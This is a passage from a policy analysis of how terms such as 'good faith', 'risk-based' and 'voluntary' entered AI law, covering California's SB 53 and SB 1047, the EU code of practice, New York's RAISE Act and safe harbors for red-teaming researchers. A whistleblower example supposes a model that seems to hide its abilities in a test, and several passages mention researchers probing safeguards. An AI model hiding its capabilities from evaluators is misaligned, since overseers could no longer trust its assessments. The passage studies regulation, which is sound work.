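| Section 230, 1996 | Moderation by websites | No explicit test | Usually the website must establish its defense |
| Copyright complaints, 1998 | Quick removal of infringing copies | No, but the owner must consider fair use | The user must prove that the owner knowingly misrepresented the facts |
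| Hacking policy, 2022 | Discovery of security flaws | Partly, because the work must be designed to avoid harm | Prosecutors assess the evidence |

Critics object that a test of honesty rewards ignorance. A manager who never asks whether a forecast is realistic can honestly believe it, while one who investigates may find something that makes the belief impossible to defend. They also say honesty is hard to disprove.

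A reasonableness test limits both problems. People gain much less by not asking questions, and an outsider can judge the basis for a forecast without knowing what the manager privately thought. Rule 175 and the exception in SB 53 both use such a test. But the test needs a standard of comparison. The Maine jury could start from what other credit unions did, while a new field may have no established practice or only a poor one.

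A stricter test can also deter the honest people whom the law is meant to encourage, as the First Circuit feared. Deterring them is easier to justify when nobody checks a statement before people act on it. Investors may buy shares as soon as they read a forecast, whereas officials can examine a bank's report before they accuse a customer. The case for requiring a reasonable basis is therefore stronger for public forecasts than for confidential reports to the government, provided that officials do examine the reports.

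## How did "good faith" enter AI laws and codes?

California's SB 53 uses "good faith" in two clauses, one for employees who report a danger and one for developers that make public statements about it. The employees' clause is older. In March 2025, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version describes protection for employees who reported false statements by developers, but no ban on the statements themselves.

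### The ban and its exception

By July 8, the bill prohibited large developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they managed it. It made no exception for honest mistakes. A week later, amendments set out by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection extended the ban to statements about whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. They also made the size of a fine depend on what the developer knew.

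The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that month that the ban lacked an intent standard. In a letter the committee reproduced, they asked legislators to limit the ban to false statements a developer made "intentionally," or at least "intentionally or recklessly."

| Version | Ban on false statements | Effect of the developer's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | None | None |
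| July 8 | Statements about catastrophic risk and its management | A separate maximum fine, still blank, for willful or reckless violations |
| July 17 | Also statements about following the developer's own protocol | A maximum of $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, rising to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous ones |
| September 5 | Much the same, with some of it extended to smaller developers | No breach if the statement was in good faith and reasonable |

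LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows amendments on September 2 and September 5. Legislators probably added the exception on September 5, because a floor analysis of that version lists it among the recent changes, while the analysis of the September 2 version does not mention it. That omission is weak evidence, though, since the earlier analysis also still called the fines "unspecified" more than six weeks after legislators had specified them.

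The July letter shows that trade groups were pressing for something like the exception. They did not get the intent standard they had asked for, which, unlike the exception, would have protected honest but careless developers.

It is still unclear who wrote the exception. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall the details of the late amendments, and that his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His office acknowledged talks with TechNet, one of the groups behind the July letter, and said the AI company Anthropic had given "technical assistance." TechNet, Anthropic or Wiener's own staff could have suggested the wording.

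The other changes mostly favored developers too. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Dropping the audits matters for the exception because an auditor's report could have helped show whether a company had a reasonable basis for its statements.

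Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and its supporters included Anthropic, labor unions and the University of California. The opponents listed in September included Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, which both represent technology companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They objected that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes." The exception covers false statements but not late or missing documents, so it does not resolve that complaint. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29.

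### Did the wording come from securities law?

The exception works much like Rule 175, the securities rule on company forecasts, but the wording is less similar. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." Rule 175 refers to forecasts made "without a reasonable basis" or disclosed "other than in good faith." Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act shares the words "in good faith and" with SB 53, but then requires that the defendant did not know the statement was false.

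Securities law is a plausible model for the exception, but there is no proof that anyone borrowed from it. No public record of the bill cites it as the source. The trade groups mentioned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, but only when they objected to the whistleblower provisions. Many other laws also combine honesty with reasonableness. For example, a 1947 federal law lets courts reduce the damages an employer owes for underpaying workers if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for thinking its conduct was legal.

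Investors can sue over a false forecast, while only California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty under SB 53. Rule 175 puts the burden of proof on the investor, but SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith. Courts often expect a party relying on an exception to prove it applies, which would put the burden on the developer.

### A statement that turns out to be wrong

Suppose a large developer announces that its new model can't substantially help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. Four months later, outside researchers show that it can. The legal outcome depends on what the developer did before the announcement and on which test the law applies.

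| What the developer did | Strict liability | Good faith alone | Good faith and reasonableness, as in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent two months testing with outside biologists, but the researchers used a technique that nobody knew at the time | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Asked the model a few dozen questions one afternoon and sincerely believed the answers settled the matter | Breach | No breach | Breach |
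| Found the ability in its own tests and hid the result | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Under strict liability, the false statement is a breach whatever the developer believed. A good-faith test excuses the afternoon of questions, but SB 53 does not. The trade groups' proposal would also have made the most difference here, because the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer intended the falsehood or was at least reckless.

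The attorney general would still have to argue about what counts as reasonable testing. Experts have not agreed how hard a developer must try to draw out a model's hidden abilities before it can say they are absent. A court could compare the developer's tests with other developers' tests, or with the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish. Even the careful developer in the first row would lose its protection if it repeated the claim after reading the researchers' results.

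A developer can also make a narrower claim, such as "Our tests found no substantial help." That may be true even if the model can give such help, but it could still mislead readers if the tests were trivial.

### Does the ban encourage silence?

Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the ban on false statements would make developers say less about dangers, since a company that says nothing can't make a false statement. One said developers already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another accepted that the ban could add to those reasons, but thought it was worthwhile if the law also forced companies to give enough detail.

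SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results before or when they release a new frontier model. But developers can be vague about their practices, because the final law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject, while the July version required a safety protocol that described those practices "in specific detail." Developers can also remove information to protect trade secrets or security.

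The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but they don't have to publish risk assessments, so they are freer than large developers to say nothing. They also have less to fear from speaking, because the civil penalty applies only to large developers. The ban probably has its strongest effect in discouraging large companies from volunteering statements in blog posts and interviews. The good-faith exception reduces this effect by protecting careful statements that turn out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer may still prefer not to test what a court considers reasonable.

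### Two tests for whistleblowers

SB 53 sets different tests for two ways an employee can report a danger. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for an employee who "believes in good faith" that the company's activities present a serious danger or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. The law protects an employee from retaliation for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager only if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that there is such a danger or violation.

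For example, a safety engineer might see one test in which a model seems to hide its abilities and sincerely conclude that the model is dangerous. She can use the anonymous channel even if her evidence is weak. If she writes to the attorney general, her protection may depend on whether a reasonable person with the same information would have suspected a danger. The lower standard makes sense inside the company, where a false alarm leads to an investigation but does not expose the company to the authorities.

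The "reasonable cause" test in SB 53 comes from California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects an employee who "has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses" a violation. SB 53 repeats those nine words and refers to section 1102.5 elsewhere.

SB 53's good-faith clause uses the same words that SB 1047, the AI safety bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had used for its own internal channel. SB 53's sponsors told legislators that the bill mirrored a recommendation from the working group Newsom had appointed to study frontier AI. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended considering "notions of 'good faith' reporting on risks found in other domains such as cybersecurity." But the clause was already in the March version of the bill, when a draft of the report was open for comment. The recommendation may have helped the sponsors defend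 the clause.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 would require employees to show more than a good-faith belief. That is true of reports to the authorities, though "reasonable cause" is the usual test in California and does not require proof. The size of the danger is a bigger obstacle, because an employee reporting a danger that breaks no law must have reason to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

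The September amendments also limited these protections to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors, including outside testers, lost their protection. Still, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers it a major success that employees can report significantly more safety issues to the authorities under the law. One of these is a false statement about a company's safety framework. An employee with reasonable cause to report such a statement would be protected even if the company later proved it had made the statement in good faith.

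### A year of presumed good faith in Europe

The European Commission used the phrase more generously in 2025. It promised that its AI Office would not treat companies as having broken the code of practice for general-purpose AI if they had signed it but did not carry out every commitment immediately. For the first year, the office would consider them to be acting in good faith and would help them comply fully.

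A company that signed was presumed to be acting in good faith, whatever it actually believed. It did not have to show that it had tried hard or that its delay was reasonable. Companies that had not signed were not promised the same treatment, even if they were equally sincere.

The Commission gave up little with the promise, because it had no power to fine providers during that year. The promise also applied to commitments under the code and left the duties in the AI Act in force. Its main value was probably to reassure companies that signing would not immediately expose them to accusations of breaking their word.

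The first-year promise ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Article 101 of the Act allows a fine only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently." A signatory that honestly but carelessly skips a required test could therefore be fined, although the Commission would have presumed its good faith a year earlier. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

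### Safe harbors for outside researchers

People outside AI companies also test models for dangers, often without permission. A researcher might ask a chatbot for extremist propaganda to see whether its safeguards work. The company's software may mistake the researcher for an extremist and suspend the account. The company could also sue for breach of its terms of service, or claim that the researcher broke the law against hacking.

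In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualified, so that companies could not limit the protections to friendly researchers. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

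The borrowing of "good faith" from computer security is well documented. Longpre and colleagues modeled their proposal on the treatment of security researchers and discussed the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. They had to extend the idea because many companies protected people who looked for security flaws, such as a way to steal customers' data, but not people who studied bias or dangerous advice.

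Good faith is harder to recognize in this kind of research than in security research. A security researcher can often show good intentions by testing on her own device or stopping before she copies any data. But a researcher who asks a model for a nerve gas recipe types the same words as someone who plans to use it. The difference may appear only afterwards, when the researcher reports the flaw. A safe harbor that relied on a person's stated motive would be easy to abuse, which is a reason to approve researchers in advance or set clear rules for their conduct.

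The US government has given this research less protection than security research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a proposed copyright exemption that would have let researchers bypass digital locks to study AI systems for bias and similar problems, although the Justice Department had supported protecting such work. The office reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not remove.

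Company policies have moved further, but unevenly. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to look for ways around its safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for the most serious ones. Programs like this protect only the people a company chooses, not everyone who acts in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting terms of service. It covers only tests of those companies' own systems.

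Signatories to the EU code agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat, and that they follow the company's disclosure rules. Because these conditions concern behavior, evaluators can check them beforehand, and nobody has to decide whether an evaluator's motives were good.

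### New York and a possible federal law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different test for false statements. The act barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents it required, so an honest mistake was not a breach, even if it was careless. This test was closer than SB 53's to what California's trade groups had wanted.

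Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes. *California's SB 53*, written by the Future of Privacy Forum that October, describes RAISE's enforcement as stricter, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors, lobbied Hochul to match California's law. According to San Francisco Public Press, she sent legislators a draft that replaced their entire bill with text "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53.

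The draft is strong evidence of copying between the two states, because it involves a whole law and the direction of the copying is clear. It would also have made New York's law stricter in one respect, since replacing "knowingly" with California's ban and exception would have exposed honest but careless developers to penalties. The companies presumably accepted this in return for lower fines and a single set of rules.

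Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after New York's legislators resisted parts of her draft. The 2026 amendments that completed the deal appear to keep California's ban and its good-faith exception. For whistleblowers, New York relies on its existing labor law, which protects employees who "reasonably believe" there is a substantial and specific danger to the public. That standard is closer to California's "reasonable cause" than to its good-faith test.

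Federal action could displace both states' wording. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress replaced those laws with a national one, it would have to decide, as the states did, whether to punish careless falsehoods or only deliberate ones.

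## Who carried these words into AI policy?

Several organizations lobbied on privacy or cybersecurity law before lobbying on AI, and some used the same vocabulary in both fields. The clearest example is the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), which had pressed the Dutch government for a risk-based GDPR. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth hosts CIPL and funds it together with 80 member companies, and CIPL usually writes its papers with their input.

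On March 22, 2021, CIPL (2021) published recommendations for the EU's coming AI law that contained versions of all three terms. It wanted a risk-based approach, "voluntary codes of conduct," and regulators who allowed for "bona fide trial and honest error." "Bona fide" is Latin for "in good faith." Because CIPL was asking for lenient enforcement rather than a defense written into the law, its request is closer to the European Commission's 2025 promise to presume good faith for a year than to the exception in SB 53.

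CIPL used "risk-based" in all three of its senses. The law would cover only a category of high-risk uses, companies would match their precautions to the risks they found, and regulators would concentrate on the most dangerous uses. But companies would help decide what counted as high-risk, because they could rebut any official example. CIPL gave the example of software that screens eye scans for diabetic damage. It thought the software might not be high-risk if it only helped urgent patients see a specialist sooner, but could be if it made the diagnosis and started treatment by itself.

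CIPL also drafted a general duty for the new law. Its clause begins "Taking into account the nature, scope, context," exactly as Article 24(1) of the GDPR does, and likewise requires "appropriate" measures that a company can demonstrate. The paper refers to the GDPR throughout, so the wording almost certainly came from there. CIPL's changes favored companies. It added "benefits" to what a company would take into account, and its measures would reduce risks "while enabling compliance," whereas the GDPR requires measures that "ensure" compliance. A footnote cites rules against money laundering as another area in which companies already run risk management programs.

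CIPL therefore carried language from privacy law into AI policy, but there is little sign that the Commission took "risk-based" from CIPL. The Commission had already chosen a risk-based approach in its White Paper of February 2020, which Access Now criticized in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. CIPL responded to the White Paper that June, and published its 2021 recommendations only 30 days before the Commission's proposal. The Commission also rejected CIPL's main idea, since its proposal did not let companies argue that a use on the high-risk list was safe. The exemptions that legislators added later are closer to what CIPL wanted, but by then many others had also asked for a narrower law.

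Natascha Gerlach, a director at CIPL, criticized the negotiations while Parliament was still debating the Act. In *The case of the EU AI Act*, she called for a "return to a risk-based approach." She cited a survey in which 33–50% of start-ups thought their technology could count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5–15%. She praised the Commission's proposal but objected to "rigid categorization" and wanted case-by-case assessments. But the proposal itself relied on fixed categories, with fewer exceptions than later versions. Her objection to the growing list of high-risk uses was stronger, but the approach she wanted to return to resembles the GDPR's self-assessment more than anything the Commission had proposed for AI.

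CIPL made a similar complaint about privacy law. *The GDPR's First Six Years* (CIPL, 2024) called accountability and the risk-based approach cornerstones of the GDPR and objected that data protection authorities did not always recognize them. In both fields, CIPL mainly wanted companies to judge their own risks and regulators to check afterwards.

### Trade groups and officials

The US Chamber of Commerce, which had insisted on a voluntary cybersecurity framework, commented on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes the Chamber's warning that "excessively burdensome requirements" in export controls could hurt American companies. The Business Software Alliance, Victoria Espinel's trade group, asked for a single "harmonized, flexible, and workable standard." IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory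 outside audits, much as the Chamber had asked NIST in 2013 to make audits optional.

These positions are consistent with what business groups had wanted in cybersecurity. However, Carvão and colleagues use "voluntary" in summarizing IBM's position and "risk-based" in summarizing Microsoft's and IBM's. Their summaries can show what the companies wanted, but the companies may not have used those words.

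Continuity is easier to document for institutions than for individual officials. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced both the cybersecurity and AI frameworks. But Elham Tabassi, who led the work on the AI framework, had spent much of her earlier career evaluating fingerprint images and other biometrics. The link between the frameworks could come more from NIST's working methods and Congress's instructions than from any one person.

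Different departments of the European Commission led the work on the GDPR and the AI Act, so we can't assume that the same people drafted both. But in a joint opinion, the EU's data protection board and supervisor noted that the AI proposal rested partly on the treaty article on data protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2021). The Commission's lawyers therefore had to deal with privacy law even if they hadn't worked on the GDPR. The board had replaced the Article 29 Working Party, which wrote the 2014 statement on the risk-based approach. The supervisor had already given an opinion on the White Paper's version of that approach (EDPS, 2020). Europe's privacy regulators discussed the phrase in both fields, but as critics and advisers rather than drafters.

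### Two large dockets

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It received about 1,450 comments, according to *What people are saying on AI Accountability*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum whose author used an AI model to summarize roughly 150 of them. Imbue, an AI company that analyzed the docket, found that businesses generally favored self-regulation. Those that accepted government rules usually wanted narrow ones, while nonprofits and academics more often wanted enforceable standards.

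The White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, open from February 6 to March 15, 2025, drew far more responses. NITRD, the federal office that published them, lists 10,068 after removing duplicates. Most came from individuals, and about 755 came from organizations, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the Action Plan responses closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the whole set. The model assigned each response to a type of organization and up to two of six "worldviews," such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate." In an initial comparison, Gemini's labels matched an OpenAI model's for about 99% of the organization types and 85% of the worldviews. After discarding 485 responses as vague or off-topic, the researchers had 16 from "Big Tech," 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society."

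This method is poorly suited to tracing vocabulary. The researchers told the model not to rely on key phrases alone, because people with different views can use the same words, such as "risk." That makes sense for classifying opinions, but it removes information that a study of wording needs. Their "Civil Society" category also combines individuals, civil rights groups and trade associations, so it groups the Chamber of Commerce with some of its usual opponents.

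Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to find recurring topics in the Action Plan responses and in the plan itself. They concluded in *Whose Voice Counts?* that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns. Tech Brew (2025) counted only one word in one document, reporting that OpenAI used "freedom" 22 times in its 15-page submission.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so their comments are a promising place to look for borrowed legal terms.

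No published study of these dockets appears to count who used "risk-based," "voluntary" and "good faith." Such a count would need to allow for the length of each comment, for example with this measure:

rate = uses of the term ÷ words in the comment × 1,000

A trade association that writes "risk-based" 12 times in a 6,000-word letter has a rate of 2 per 1,000 words. A person who writes it once in a 200-word comment has a rate of 5 per 1,000, although the association relies on the term more. Researchers would therefore also need to report how many commenters of each type used the term at all. They would have to remove passages copied from the government's questions and count trade associations separately from nonprofits.

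Researchers would also have to read a sample of the uses. Access Now used "risk-based" repeatedly to oppose it, while CIPL used the term for three different arrangements. "Voluntary" might describe a safety standard or a patient's consent to share data. Two people could label the same sample independently to check whether the categories were clear. To study borrowing, researchers would then need to run the same count on older dockets, such as the 2013 comments to NIST on cybersecurity.

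Even a good count would not show whose comments officials followed. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often mention comments to protect a rule from legal challenge.

### What OpenAI asked the EU to change

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the European Commission's records of its meetings with OpenAI and a seven-page paper the company had sent to EU officials. Time magazine obtained both through freedom-of-information requests.

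Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they wanted the Commission to "clarify the risk framework" and feared that the law would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. In September, OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT, though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. Time called the version that Parliament approved in June 2023 the final text, but negotiations continued for months, so the table also includes the adopted law.

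| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's version, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate, lighter duties for "foundation models" | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for those posing systemic risk |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass as human work | Amendment absent | Amendment absent, but some AI-generated content needs a label |
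| Exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Listed uses are high-risk only if they pose a significant risk | Providers can claim an exemption under four conditions |

Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Time that the new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI." OpenAI had good reason to be satisfied, but its requests don't prove that it caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views.

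The idea behind the exemption was also older than OpenAI's paper. In 2020 the Commission gave hospital appointment systems as an example of AI that was not dangerous enough to regulate, and CIPL made its argument about eye scans in 2021. The Council had OpenAI's paper in September 2022, but in December it proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Earlier Council drafts would help establish whether the exemption for minor uses came before or after OpenAI's request.

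The Commission had proposed its high-risk category more than a year before the June meeting, so OpenAI did not supply the vocabulary, whatever effect it had on the Act's scope. OpenAI used the category to argue that its products did not belong in it.

### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The interviewees were AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers wanted to know how companies influence policy and whether this had led to "regulatory capture," which they define as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest.

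The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways that companies might exert influence and asked which mattered most. In fifteen interviews, people identified agenda-setting, which includes deciding which problems officials discuss and how they describe them. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in thirteen, influence through academics in ten, and control over information in nine. One interviewee said that 77% of the AI meetings registered by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry. The figure is evidence of industry's access but doesn't show what anyone asked for in those meetings.

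Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

The finding about agenda-setting is relevant to vocabulary because companies that all call a "risk-based" law the sensible choice can make other choices seem extreme. But the researchers recorded what experts believed and did not trace particular words. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers found some of them through referrals, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some answers.

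Later studies have tested parts of this account. Researchers from Edinburgh and other universities found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about AI policy, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, since businesses cited less evidence than most other groups did. The two findings are compatible because a company with regular access to officials has less need to persuade them through public comments.

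### Pressure, familiar tools or coincidence?

Companies may have pressed officials to adopt these terms, officials may have reused tools they knew, or people may have arrived at the same solution independently. Each would leave different evidence. If companies succeeded in pressing officials, there should be a request that came before the change and resembles it. If officials reused familiar tools, there should be citations to older laws or long passages copied from them, often with their procedures. If people arrived at the solution independently, there should be similar ideas with little shared wording and no clear contact between the people involved. The table applies the four tests of borrowing.

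| Test | "Risk-based" in the EU AI Act | "Voluntary" in the US law behind NIST's AI framework | "Good faith" in SB 53's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit citation | The Commission cited product law for the Act's procedures, but not for this phrase | No citation of the cybersecurity law, but both amend the same statute | None |
| Copied wording | The definition of risk matches older product law, but the phrase is too short to trace | Two eight-word sequences match the cybersecurity law | Too little matches securities law |
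| Same people or organizations | CIPL, DIGITALEUROPE and privacy regulators | NIST | No link to securities law documented |
| Timing | CIPL's 2021 paper came too late to supply the phrase | The cybersecurity law came six years earlier | Many older laws could be the source |

The best explanation for "risk-based" is that officials reused it from earlier EU law. The AI Act's product-safety procedures and definition of risk are too specific to be a coincidence, and the GDPR had made the phrase familiar in Brussels. The Commission could still have come up with the phrase independently, since any legislator who wants to limit costs may decide to regulate only the most dangerous uses. Industry pressure better explains some of the later arguments over which uses were dangerous enough to regulate.

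Business groups had pressed for a "voluntary" approach to cybersecurity, and the drafters of the 2020 AI law reused the wording of the statute that adopted that approach. The Chamber didn't need to win the argument again, because the statute already contained the kind of framework it wanted. "Voluntary" probably arose independently in the White House's 2023 commitments, since no statute let officials impose those duties.

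"Good faith" has no single explanation. The proposed safe harbors for AI researchers openly reuse an idea from computer security. In California, trade groups applied pressure before the good-faith exception appeared, but who wrote the exception is still unknown. Lawyers use "good faith" so often that a legislative drafter could have chosen it without thinking of securities law.

These explanations are hardest to separate when officials reuse a tool that companies helped to shape. CIPL and other lobbyists promoted the risk-based approach during the GDPR negotiations, and the Commission could later have adopted it for AI as an ordinary part of European law. A 2019 letter asking the Commission for a "risk-based" AI law would strengthen the case for direct pressure, especially if the White Paper repeated several of its sentences. An earlier internal draft containing the phrase would weaken that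 case.

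## How do these words change what AI developers must do?

California's legislature has passed two AI safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener, aimed at much the same companies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep their models from being unreasonably dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish and follow safety rules that they write themselves.

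### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

By June 2024, SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power. A developer could claim an exemption from most of the bill's duties if a model had no "hazardous capability," such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. To claim the exemption under the spring version, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none and would not come close to having one. It also added a definition stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

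The June version also had a good-faith clause. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption would still be in compliance if it had made a "good faith error," reported it within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model. This clause excused a mistake about how dangerous the model was, while the exception in SB 53 excuses only a mistaken statement.

A developer without the exemption had to write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), by July the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably serious harm. In the final text, passed at the end of August, the California Legislature replaced reasonable assurance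 with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same position.

Whether a developer has taken reasonable care depends on its conduct, while reasonable assurance depends on the evidence about the model. If a developer spends three months testing a model with outside biologists and the results are still ambiguous, it may well have taken reasonable care, because a careful developer could have done no more. But it can hardly give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. EU governments had a similar argument about whether the GDPR should make companies "ensure" compliance.

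The change was smaller than it looks, because the final bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that had taken care but was still uncertain might therefore have had to hold its model back. "Reasonable assurance" had also been a weaker requirement than opponents claimed. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, critics said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, although the bill expressly stated that certainty was not required. Brookings thinks this misreading probably contributed to the phrase's removal. That is plausible, but companies had other complaints about the same part of the bill.

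### The letters about SB 1047

Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed requests. On July 23, 2024, it told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected mainly that the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol before anyone had suffered harm. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and gave its own safety policy as an example. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy but still found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product.

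Anthropic proposed that the state require a protocol but let each developer decide its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state would punish developers for little besides failing to publish or follow the protocol, or lying about it. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would be "a factor in determining whether the developer exercised 'reasonable care.'" Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have issued safety guidance.

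Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the agency, limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and made the quality of the protocol relevant to reasonable care. The timing and the shared wording are good evidence that the letter influenced the amendments. But the idea of judging a developer by its protocol was already in the June version, which directed the agency to draft jury instructions on whether a protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The final list of factors repeats those words. Anthropic seems to have persuaded legislators to give an existing idea a bigger role.

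On August 21, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Anthropic was still uneasy about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

Other critics objected to more than the bill's wording, and no choice between "assurance" and "care" could have satisfied them. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day, arguing that the federal government should regulate threats to national security. It suggested no new wording. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mostly objected to a state regulating these threats at all. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz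 (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto and called the requirements "premature."

Newsom gave different reasons. He complained that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them "in high-risk environments" or for critical decisions, so he was in effect asking for a more risk-based law.

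### SB 53 and the company's own rules

SB 53 does little to answer that complaint. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of how people use their models. It mainly changes what those developers must do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final version, calls the approach "very light-touch" and says the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose.

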